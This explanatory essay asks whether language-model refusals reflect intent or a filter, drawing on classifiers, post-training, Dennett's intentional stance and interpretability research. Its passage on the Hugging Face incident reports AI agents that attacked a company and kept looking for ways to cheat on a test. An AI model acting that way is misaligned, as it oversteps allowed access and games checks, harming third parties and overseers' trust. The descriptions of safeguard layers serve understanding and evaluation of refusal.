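# Are language models "happy" to write harmful text? Refusal and compliance described as intent or as a filter

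## How a language model comes to refuse or comply

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it. Their developers also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, malware or fraud. A model that usually refuses such requests will occasionally comply. People often describe this with a sentence like "the model is happy to complete harmful text once you get past the guardrails".

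That sentence mixes two descriptions. "Happy to" belongs to the intent framing, which describes a model's refusal or compliance in terms of what it wants, what it is willing to do or what someone has persuaded it of. "Complete text" and "get past the guardrails" belong to the filter framing, which treats refusal as a barrier around a text predictor and compliance as a failure of that barrier. Suppose a chatbot writes a phishing email that its developer trained it to decline. Someone using the intent framing would say "it agreed to write the phishing email", while someone using the filter framing would say "the phishing email got through". Both describe the same output, but they are hard to combine. If a barrier did all the declining, it would be odd to call the text predictor behind it happy to write the email, because the predictor has no view on phishing.

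Both casual and professional writers mix descriptions of refusal and compliance as intent with descriptions of them as a filter. Calm Down Ben's *The Free Willy Test*, a comic blog post about asking chatbots for help with stealing an orca, describes them as "perfectly happy to engage" with one question but blames over-engineered guardrails when they refuse others. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of test prompts on national-security risks, is meant to measure both a model's "willingness to comply" with malicious requests and the robustness of its "safeguards", as if they were the same quantity.

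In this report, a refusal is a reply by the model itself that declines a request. Compliance is a reply that gives what the user asked for, whatever the cause. These definitions are narrower than the everyday ones and imply nothing about what the model wants. Many replies fall between the two, such as one that explains how a scam works but doesn't write the scam. OpenAI now accounts for this when it scores many of its tests. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model it released that September, is whether a reply stays within policy, which a reply can do without being a refusal.

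### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because the choice is usually partly random, the same request can get different replies.

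In the first phase of training, developers adjust the model until it predicts its training text well. This text includes material such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. A model that has gone through only this phase is a base model. Predicting text well is harder than it sounds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which takes some grasp of multiplication to continue correctly. Another example is a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, not knowing that he is after the same job. To continue it plausibly, the model has to represent what each of them wants.

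A base model has not yet been trained on which requests to decline. Given a harmful question, it continues the text as documents containing such questions often do. It might produce an answer, a rebuke from another forum user, or more questions of the same kind.

A base model can act as a crude assistant without further training if you format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model write the assistant's next turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021, as Marks and colleagues recount, by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real one. The model is still predicting text, but the samples make a helpful answer the most likely continuation.

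Developers then change the model itself in post-training. They run it on dialogues of this kind and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which probabilities it computes, to make replies they like more probable and replies they dislike less probable. Most refusals result from this training. If a developer rewards replies that turn down requests for malware, the model will assign a high probability to openings like "I can't help with that" after such a request, and a low probability to the first words of an answer. That low probability is still above zero, which is one reason a model that nearly always declines a request will occasionally answer it.

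This picture is a little too simple for current models, many of which write out their reasoning at length before they reply. OpenAI trains its models to do this and says the reasoning helps them follow its policies. A refusal may therefore come after several paragraphs about the request rather than in the first few words. But the model also generates those paragraphs token by token, using the same weights.

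The last piece is the character, the consistent speaker, such as a named assistant, whose words the model produces. Marks and colleagues distinguish strictly between the character and the model. They think it makes sense to talk about the beliefs and goals of a character in a story, but that it is much riskier to attribute them to the program that generates the story. How much can be concluded from this distinction is disputed, but it does show that the subject of "the model is happy to" is ambiguous. The speaker in the dialogue could be happy in the way that someone in a novel is happy, whether or not the program is.

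### Three things people call a guardrail

"Guardrail" is a loose word for any safeguard. It can mean a trained disposition in the model's weights, a written instruction in the prompt, or an external classifier. These work so differently that "get past the guardrails" is very vague unless one knows which the speaker means.

The trained disposition is the tendency to refuse or comply that a model acquires in post-training. The same weights produce both help with chemistry homework and the refusal to help with a nerve agent, and they are used to compute every token of the reply, so the disposition is not a separate step that a request passes through. It can also vary by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to decline a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

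A written instruction is ordinary text that a developer puts ahead of the user's message, usually where the user doesn't see it. A company that builds a homework helper might write "do not discuss weapons". The model reads this instruction before it produces the first token of its reply. The instruction can't block anything, and it works only to the extent that post-training has taught the model to follow such instructions and rank them above what the user types. OpenAI tests this ranking with prompts in which a user tries to override the higher-ranking text, and reports a score of 99.99% for Astra.

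An external classifier, the mechanism that does resemble a filter, is a separate program that inspects requests or replies and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for two of its 2026 models, classifiers run on every user request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, which can come before the reply begins or partway through it.

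In Anthropic's apps, many blocked requests go automatically to a less capable model, so the user often sees a notice of the switch rather than a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains what happens when a classifier interrupts a reply and the programmer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback. The system keeps the partial text, marks the boundary, and has the second model continue from there. Because two models wrote the finished answer, saying that "the model agreed" to write it leaves unclear which model is meant. It also leaves out that a separate program cut off the first model's reply.

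An external filter can still use information from inside the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. A detector called a probe, which takes little compute, reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and screens all traffic. Whatever it flags goes to a second check, which takes more compute and looks at the request and the reply together. Because a flag from the probe only triggers this second check, a fair number of false alarms is acceptable at the first stage. In one month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system blocked 0.05% of harmless queries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has also added classifiers on activations. Such a probe takes its evidence from inside the model, but a separate mechanism still does the blocking, and the model itself might have refused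 or complied.

Anthropic describes this filter in terms of intent, comparing the activations to "gut intuitions" that come before Claude has "made a conscious decision about what to do". The probe relies on a pattern that accompanies harmful content, and it would work just as well if Claude made no decision at all.

Developers regularly separate the layers in practice. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to decline) with the production safeguards off, and warns that the results measure only one layer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of new releases, describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells to organisations it has verified, as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. If the underlying model is the same, the two must differ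 mostly in what surrounds the weights.

### A thousand identical requests

This matters for anyone who reports what a model "refused". In an invented example, a tester sends the same harmful request 1,000 times. The model declines 980 times and answers 20 times. An external classifier that inspects only the answers stops 18 of them, and the other 2 reach the user.

The tester then reports that the system refused 998 of 1,000 requests. This is accurate about what users receive but wrong about the model, because in 18 of those cases the model wrote the answer and another program withheld it. Comparing this system with a second invented one, which has a much weaker disposition to refuse and a much better classifier, shows how much the total can leave out.

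| Invented figures, 1,000 requests each | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | 980 | 500 |
| The model answers | 20 | 500 |
| The classifier stops the answer | 18 | 498 |
| The answer reaches the user | 2 | 2 |
| Total in a merged report of "refused" | 998 | 998 |
| Answers that reach the user with the classifier off | 20 | 500 |

The merged report gives both systems the same score, even though the model in System B complies half the time. Anyone who runs that model without the classifier will soon see it comply.

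Neither framing describes all the cases well. The filter framing is literally true of the 18 stopped answers, because a barrier separate from the model blocked them. It is false to say the model was unwilling to give those answers. The 980 refusals involved no separate barrier, so the filter framing fits them only in a looser sense, if at all, depending on how refusal works inside the model. The intent framing also fits the 20 answers awkwardly. The requests were all identical, so the model refused some and answered others because different tokens were sampled, not because anyone persuaded it.

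Real systems are more complicated than the example, mainly because their classifiers also screen requests. When a classifier blocks a request before the model produces anything, there is no reply to count, so the tester can't tell whether the model would have declined. The tester then can't observe the 980 in the table without switching the classifier off.

Model refusals and classifier blocks do get merged in practice. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the response comes back with the stop reason "refusal". Bricken and colleagues state that classifier blocks are "distinct from model refusals", but also that both come back under this label. Another field can name the classifier responsible (one for cybersecurity, one for biology, one for attempts to extract the model's reasoning). When that field is empty, the programmer sees only the word "refusal".

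Other documents use different names for the same sort of event. In one example for programmers, Anthropic explains the stop reason as "Claude refused to generate a response", which sounds like a decision by the character, and then links to an explanation of the "safety filters" on its programming interface. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says the same label appears when "streaming classifiers intervene". The testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, records a classifier's block on Fable 5 as "content_filter". Someone who learns the vocabulary from these labels could adopt either framing, depending on which page they read.

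A published refusal rate may reflect the model's training, separate safeguards such as classifiers, or both, so it's worth checking which layers a test covered. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes this to work on the model layer, so its claim is about the model's trained disposition. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The company tested closed models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever safeguards those include, and ran openly downloadable models on its own machines without classifiers. This was sensible, since a motivated person would get at each kind of model the same way. But it means that only the closed models' refusal rates can include blocks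 by a classifier, so a gap between a closed model and an open one may have nothing to do with what either learned to decline.

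## What "happy to", "willing" and "wants" can mean

Suppose a tester switches off every classifier and finds that a model writes a phishing email whenever someone asks for one. The sentence "the model is happy to write phishing emails" is then clearly about the model and not the classifiers, but its meaning is still unclear. It could mean only that nothing in the model prevents it from writing them, or that the model enjoys writing them.

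These words can each mean more than one thing. *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* (Cheung, 2026) traces three senses of "want". It first meant to lack something, as when a writer in *The Spectator* in 1711 described a whip that wanted a lash. Later it also meant to need something, as in "the motor wants a tune-up". The sense of desiring something dates only from the 18th century. People still say that a cat wants in because it is scratching at the door, without asking what the cat feels.

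### Four readings

The weakest reading of these words is that the model does something when asked and nothing in it resists. A tester can check this by making the same request many times and counting the refusals, including partial ones such as evasions or suspiciously poor work. One success proves little, and the model that answered only 20 of a thousand identical requests was not happy to answer them even in this sense. If a different wording got an answer every time, the model would be happy to answer that wording, which is a narrower claim.

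A stronger reading is pursuit, where the system's behaviour reliably works toward an outcome even when circumstances change. One can test for this by blocking the usual route to see whether the system finds another, or by supplying the outcome to see whether it stops working toward it. Watching alone isn't enough, because people see pursuit very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel in which viewers took moving triangles and circles for characters who chase, fight and escape. The animators had fixed every path in advance, so if they had moved the circle elsewhere, the triangle would still have followed the circle's original path.

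A stronger reading still is that the system has a preference, meaning an internal state that plays the same role as a preference in a person. For example, someone's wish for a quiet evening combines with the belief that a party will be loud, competes with the wish to see a friend who is going, and affects other choices, such as where to book a holiday. Evidence for a preference has to come partly from inside the system. Researchers would need to find a state that ranks the options before the system acts, and show that altering this state changes the choice.

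On the strongest reading, these words mean that the system feels something, such as pleasure in the task or discomfort about it. There is no agreed test for this in machines. A person's report of a feeling is normally good evidence, but post-training can make a model likely to write "I'd be happy to help!" whether or not it feels anything. Freire and colleagues report that psychologists separate two kinds of mental capacity that people attribute to things, agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (pain, pleasure, hunger). Someone can therefore attribute agency to a system without believing that it has experience.

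The readings are ordered by how much they claim about the system's workings, but a stronger reading doesn't always include the weaker ones. A patient can want dental treatment and dread it, so pursuing something doesn't require a lack of resistance to it. There is also a dispute about whether the top two readings, preference and feeling, are separable. On some theories of desire, only something that can feel pleasure or displeasure can have desires, so there would be no preference without feeling.

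### Happy to, but not wanting to

When people say they are "happy to" do something, they normally mean only that they don't mind doing it. Someone who tells a neighbour "I'm happy to feed your cat" means that the neighbour needn't worry about imposing. They wouldn't look for other chances to feed a cat if the neighbour cancelled the trip. "Willing" means much the same with less warmth. The "willingness to comply" that Scale AI set out to measure is willingness in this sense, because it can be established by counting replies.

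Except where it means "needs", as in "the motor wants a tune-up", "wants" implies at least that the subject pursues something. A neighbour who wanted to feed your cat while you were away would drop hints, and would be disappointed if you cancelled the trip. Willingness and wanting can each occur without the other. A chess program will give up its queen to force checkmate, although losing queens isn't one of its aims. Someone who has given up smoking may want a cigarette and still be unwilling to smoke one.

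So a model can be happy to write something that it does not want to write. A tester can show that a model is happy to write phishing emails just by asking for some, but showing that it wants to write them requires looking at what it does when nobody asks. For example, it might steer an unrelated conversation toward phishing or slip a deceptive link into an ordinary business email. A model that writes a phishing email on request and then helps just as readily with a recipe gives no sign of wanting to write phishing emails. If a model is merely happy to write them, the harm depends on someone asking, whereas a model that wanted to write them could cause harm in conversations with honest users.

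Even if complying with a request always involves wanting something, a model that writes a phishing email needn't want phishing emails. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. They ask a question, for example, because they want to know something and think the other person may have the answer. He asks whether language models also answer questions and comply with instructions for reasons, or merely produce text mechanically, like a parrot or a printer. A typist can type a libellous letter because they want to do the job, without wanting to libel anyone. If models do have reasons, one that writes whatever users ask for might have an equally general aim.

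### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when to attribute wants to a machine. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", that an opponent might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, the opponent would predict the computer's move from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation is hopeless. People mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, the opponent would ignore the physics, assume that every part works as designed, and work out the move from the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent would work out the most rational move given the computer's goals, the rules and the information it has, and expect that move. Dennett thought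 that the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the opponent had to treat the machine "rather like an intelligent human opponent".

Predictions of this sort can fail because the machine breaks, its programmer left a weakness in it, or the person predicting is worse at chess, but Dennett argues that they come true often enough to be worth making. He calls the computer's goals its desires, but doesn't insist on the word, since an opponent who called them "goal-specifications" would make the same predictions. He considers the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

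This applies fairly well to chatbots. A user who wants to predict how an assistant will respond to a borderline request can ask what someone who wanted to be helpful and avoid harm would do. An engineer who wants to change how often the assistant refuses will look at its training instead, which doesn't contradict the user's approach.

Dennett's (1981) basic rule in *True Believers* is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. For people, these begin with desires for things such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and grow to include whatever they believe will get them these things. Speech then adds far more specific desires. Nobody would guess that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless the diner said so.

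Both sources of evidence are weaker for language models. A model doesn't need food, and people disagree about its purpose, which might be to predict text, satisfy the user or follow the developer's policy. These purposes suggest different replies to a request for a phishing email. A model can also write what any diner would say to order the omelette, so its words are poor evidence of a desire unless one knows whose voice it is using.

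Dennett's claim also became stronger between the two essays. In 1971 he said that his definition did not require an intentional system really to have beliefs and desires. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, but the only way to confirm that it does is to see how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

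Dennett calls it objective because, he argues, human affairs contain patterns that absorb physical disturbances, and talk of beliefs and desires describes these patterns. In a passage of *True Believers* reproduced on a Lancaster University page, *The intentional stance*, a Martian charts the physical paths of everything involved while an Earthling predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires. The Earthling's prediction comes true after all the twists in those paths, and its success would look miraculous to anyone who knew only the physics. This is close to the pursuit reading, on which a system shows that it wants something by reaching the same outcome by different routes.

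The usual objection is that this attributes wants to too many things. Dennett himself says the strategy works on clams, and on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. It also works on apple trees, some varieties of which can be called more cautious than others about concluding that it is spring. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. If successful prediction is enough to show that something has wants, then lightning has them, and saying that a chatbot does too tells us very little.

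The 1971 essay partly answers this. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to assume good design and when prediction from the other two stances is impractical. Lightning fails the first condition because nobody designed it. A thermostat is designed, but anyone who knows what it is for can predict it just as well from the design stance, so attributing "beliefs" to it adds nothing. The chess program meets both conditions.

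This answer has the drawback of making wants depend partly on what the person predicting can calculate. An engineer with unlimited computing power could predict the chess program from its code, without attributing desires to it. Dennett accepted this in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. Anyone who thinks that wanting is a fact about whoever does the wanting will find this hard to accept. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a more radical position that Dennett sketched in 1987 as an emerging consensus. On this position, there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, although the vocabulary is "practically indispensable". That would put chatbots and people on the same footing, because neither would literally want anything.

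The word "voluminously" may be the most useful part of Dennett's criterion for the question about harmful text, because it means that an attribution should support many different predictions. "The assistant wants to be helpful" does this reasonably well, since it suggests how the assistant will handle a vague question, a typo or a request with a mistaken premise. "The model wants to write harmful text" adds nothing to the observation behind it if it predicts only that the model will write harmful text when asked.

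### McCarthy's thermostat and Gowers's definition

In the Stanford memo *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what is known about the machine's state. He considered an ascription legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine.

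Separating legitimacy from usefulness somewhat weakens the objection that such descriptions are too easy to make. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees can be legitimate but pointless. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a set of reading notes, credits such a thermostat with only three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about tomorrow's weather. Being conservative means ascribing no more than this, and the same approach works just as well for chatbots. "The assistant wants to avoid helping with fraud" is legitimate if it tells an engineer what it would tell an employer about an employee, for instance that refusals are likely even when a customer rephrases the request. It doesn't follow that the assistant would feel guilty about a lapse, as the employee might.

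The mathematician Timothy Gowers came to the same question while thinking about whether AI might kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls discussing this in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. He now puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Cheung quotes him defining wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. This is the pursuit reading, and it explicitly excludes felt urges.

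Cheung writes Gowers's argument about extinction as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

W means that AI has any wants, K that one of them is to kill everyone, and A that it has the power to do so. Because Gowers's definition is so easy to meet, P(W) is close to 1 and barely reduces the product. The disagreement is then about P(K | W), which concerns what the AI wants. Refusals are similar, since granting that a chatbot has wants in Gowers's sense leaves open whether it wants to write harmful text.

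Cheung's main evidence is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company while working on a cybersecurity test. He reports that the people who wrote the test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are accidentally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with an impossible task kept looking for ways to cheat. That fits the pursuit reading well, because the agents looked for another route when the normal one was closed. Their goal was less obvious, and Cheung notes that early reports got the motive wrong.

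Cheung also argues that a model trained with a reward is built to be very good at getting it, and in this sense wants the reward. This seems hasty, because a model that earned reward by declining malware requests might be pursuing the reward or might just be disposed to decline such requests. Both would produce the same behaviour during training. Telling them apart would require a situation in which helping with malware earned the reward and the model recognised this.

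### Whether behaviour is enough

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the philosophical view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, very simple creatures could have such attitudes, and that having them does not require consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

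They bring it in to deal with a puzzle. Some people regard language models as cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what humans have written and create nothing new. A photocopier is "happy" to copy a phishing email only in the sense that it doesn't resist. If language models were like that, "no resistance" would be the only one of the four readings that applied to them. But models sometimes seem to use a new name for a new thing, and it is hard to see how that name could get its meaning from earlier human text. It could get its meaning from the model's own beliefs, desires and intentions, if the model has them, and an interpretationist can attribute these without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

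In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining the models' internal representations and dispositions to act. Their approach therefore bears on both the preference reading and pursuit. What counts as an internal representation is disputed. They survey several theories, including informational ones, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about, and structural ones, on which a state's organisation must mirror that of the thing it represents.

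The two approaches would disagree about two imaginary chess programs that make the same move in every possible position. One program compares the consequences of each possible move. The other looks up its move in an impossibly large table filled in beforehand. An interpretationist has the same grounds for saying that each program wants to win, while someone who requires a preference would say so only of the program that compares moves.

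The interpretationist can reply that people attribute wants to one another without looking inside anyone's head, but people can assume that other heads work roughly like their own. A language model has learned from human text and may produce human-looking behaviour in a quite different way, so it could match a person on every case anyone has tried and then differ on the next one. This could affect which requests a model refuses. An assistant with something like a preference against helping with fraud should decline an unfamiliar kind of fraud once it recognises it as fraud, but an assistant that has only learned what typical requests for fraud look like might not.

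### Five test cases

The table applies the four readings to five systems. Where the verdict depends on the theory, it gives the one that seems most plausible.

| Case | No resistance | Pursuit | Preference | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat heats a cold room | Yes | Yes, by a single means | Barely: it has a set temperature | No sign |
| A chess program gives up its queen to win | Yes | Yes, of checkmate | Arguably: it scores positions | No sign |
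| A company expands abroad | Yes, even if some staff object | Yes, by many means | Yes, in its plans, budgets and decisions | In its staff, with no sign of any in the company itself |
| A base model continues a villain's speech | Yes | By the villain, within the story | It represents the villain's aim, which is not the same as sharing it | No sign |
| An assistant declines to write a phishing email | No | Of not writing it, if it also declines other wordings | Open | No agreed test |

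The thermostat can pursue its goal only by switching the boiler on and off. If someone opens a window, it keeps the boiler on for longer, but if the boiler breaks, it does nothing else to warm the room. The chess program can pursue its goal in many more ways, though only on the board. Dennett himself called its rationality "pinched and artificial".

People say that a company wants to expand into Brazil, though hardly anyone thinks it feels a longing for Brazil. From that description, they can predict that the company will find another supplier if one drops out, and that it will weigh the expansion against other plans for the same money. Someone who insists that wanting requires feeling has to treat this as a figure of speech, even though business reporters and competitors ordinarily talk this way. Willingness also depends on which subject one picks, since a company may be happy to give a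 refund when the clerk at the counter is not.

The choice of subject matters even more with the base model, because a character can pursue a goal that the model does not. Suppose the text so far is a story in which a poisoner explains to an accomplice how he will murder an heir. The base model will continue the speech, since no post-training has taught it to decline. If the story then has the heir leave town, the poisoner's next lines will probably contain a new plan, as if the model were pursuing the murder. But if the text changes to a critic's review of the story, the model continues the review instead of the plan.

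The model does have to represent what the villain wants. That representation shapes what the villain says next, so within the story it functions partly like a preference. A novelist uses knowledge of a murderer's motives in the same way without wanting anyone dead. The base model is therefore "happy to" write the speech in the weakest sense of the phrase, but anyone who says it wants the murder is confusing it with one of its characters.

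The assistant that declines differs from the other four because it resists, so "happy to" is false of it. It is harder to tell from a single refusal whether it wants anything, because the refusal might be a reaction to one word in the request. If it also declines when the user rewords the request, switches language or splits the task into innocent-looking pieces, there is some evidence that it is pursuing an outcome, namely that it does not supply the email. That aim is modest, since the assistant normally doesn't try to stop the user from writing the email unaided, whereas someone who wanted to prevent the fraud might.

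## Is refusal a filter on an indifferent text predictor?

Someone who favours the filter framing can accept all of these distinctions about wanting and still think them irrelevant to refusals, because the text predictor behind the barrier is indifferent to what it writes. The argument goes like this:

1. A base model will continue any text, however harmful.
2. Post-training adds a barrier to this predictor and otherwise leaves it as it was.
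3. So whatever appears when the barrier fails is what the model would do by default.

External classifiers are literally filters, so the argument is only about refusals that the model writes itself. It is appealing because it explains how the same model can refuse to write malware for one user and write it for another, without supposing that the model's intentions changed. It also makes claims about how models work, most of which researchers have tested.

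### What base models do with harmful requests

In 2024, people commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and to the chat model built from each. They generated replies by always taking the most probable next token, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

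This scoring is crude because it misses refusals that open in another way. Kissane and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact rates, since small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a base model's output. But even a rough figure of 48% is hard to reconcile with a model that answers anything.

The base models may refuse because their training data included chatbot replies. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and web text collected since then contains many of its refusals, which a base model learns to predict like any other text. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out later, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. But the third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT existed, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas the chat model built from it gave long moral explanations.

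Readers of the post suggested other causes for the refusals. One is that the training text of newer base models has been filtered or includes text written by chatbots. Google removed "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from Gemma 2's training text, and Qwen's developers used text written by their own earlier models, at least for the version after the one tested. Another is that assistants in ordinary writing often turn down improper requests. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". In a further test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B, a base model with publicly documented training text, refused 13% of harmful requests. This suggests that chatbot text and filtering explain some of the refusals but not all of them.

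More recent work has also found that base models sometimes refuse. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that they explicitly refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. Developers can also strengthen this tendency before post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On one test of harmful completions, attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time against the resulting base model, 1.01% against a variant, and 9.89% against an ordinary base model.

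*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, includes an even clearer case. The researchers used only harmless mathematics problems to teach some base models to follow instructions. The models then also followed instructions on other topics, but some often refused harmful ones, although nothing in those problems had taught them to refuse.

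A base model will continue any text, but it won't necessarily answer any request, because a refusal is also a continuation. The filter argument assumes that the model produces the harmful answer unless something stops it. But for nearly half of the requests that Kissane and colleagues tried, the most likely continuation was a refusal. The base model may still be indifferent in another sense, since a model that refuses as an assistant will continue a poisoner's speech in a story.

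### Whether the refusal is separate from the rest

The claim that post-training adds a barrier and leaves the predictor unchanged has two parts. The first is that refusal is separate from whatever lies behind it, and the second is that post-training hasn't changed what lies behind it.

There is good evidence that a model's judgement that a request is harmful is internally separate from its tendency to refuse. The two usually go together, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

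They used three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and recorded each model's activations at two points. One was the end of the user's request, and the other was the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each point they averaged the activations over harmful requests that the model refused, and over harmless requests that it answered. This gave two centres, and they checked which centre each exception was closer to. At the end of the request, the score for a set of activations h is:

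s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the two centres, and cos is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues average this score over all the model's layers and call the result the model's "belief" about harmfulness.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer were mostly still closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse were mostly closer to the harmless one. By the end of the whole input, the requests were instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them. A model could therefore refuse a harmless question even though, just before, its activations had been closer to those of harmless requests.

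When Zhao and colleagues then altered the representation of harmfulness, the models changed their answers to a question about whether a request could cause harm. Altering the representation of refusal mostly left those answers unchanged. They also found that models that later came to accept harmful requests still scored those requests almost exactly as harmful as before.

These results support the filter view because a refusal can fail while the judgement behind it stays in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that different kinds of refusal look distinct inside a model but act as a single control. Strengthening any of them made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. This control resembles a filter because it has the same effect whatever the reason for refusing.

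But the same results make it harder to call the predictor indifferent, at least if that means it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a model's grasp of right and wrong forms during pretraining, and that the decision to refuse draws on only part of it. A defender of the filter view can correctly reply that registering harm isn't the same as minding it, since a database can mark a chemical as toxic without caring whether anyone drinks it. But people also judge one way and act another. Someone can think a third drink is a mistake and still order it, which doesn't show that their judgement was never connected to what they want. Separate representations of harm and refusal are therefore compatible both with a model that is indifferent to harm and with one that isn't.

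Models also don't always register a request as harmful when they comply with it. Zhao and colleagues tested their harmfulness score as a detector on harmful requests that the models had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. In nearly half of Qwen2's lapses, the model's activations didn't mark the request as harmful. Those lapses look more like errors of judgement than like a filter failing after a correct judgement. All three models are also small and old, and a current model that reasons at length before replying may connect judging harm and refusing more closely.

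The claim that post-training leaves the predictor unchanged is much weaker. Kissane and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma used the same internal representation to refuse, and that post-training seemed to strengthen it. In LLaMA 1, post-training seemed to add something different. Only the LLaMA result resembles adding a barrier to a predictor that lacked one.

Post-training also changes things that have little to do with refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that post-training rotates the model's moral representation by about 40 degrees and then changes it no further. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Brazilek and Seawell (2026) found that ordinary post-training for helpfulness can erode compassionate values that a model learned earlier, to a degree that depends on the subject. If post-training only added a filter to a text predictor,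 it shouldn't affect what the predictor had learned about compassion.

### Refusals that follow the wording

The better evidence for the filter framing comes from models' refusal behavior. If refusal were a crude filter, it would depend mostly on how a request looks and little on what the user is trying to do.

Early chat models often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Stanford's AIMS page on *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs such requests with unsafe ones that look similar. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99, out of 1, for six models of that year, and AIMS marks the test as saturated.

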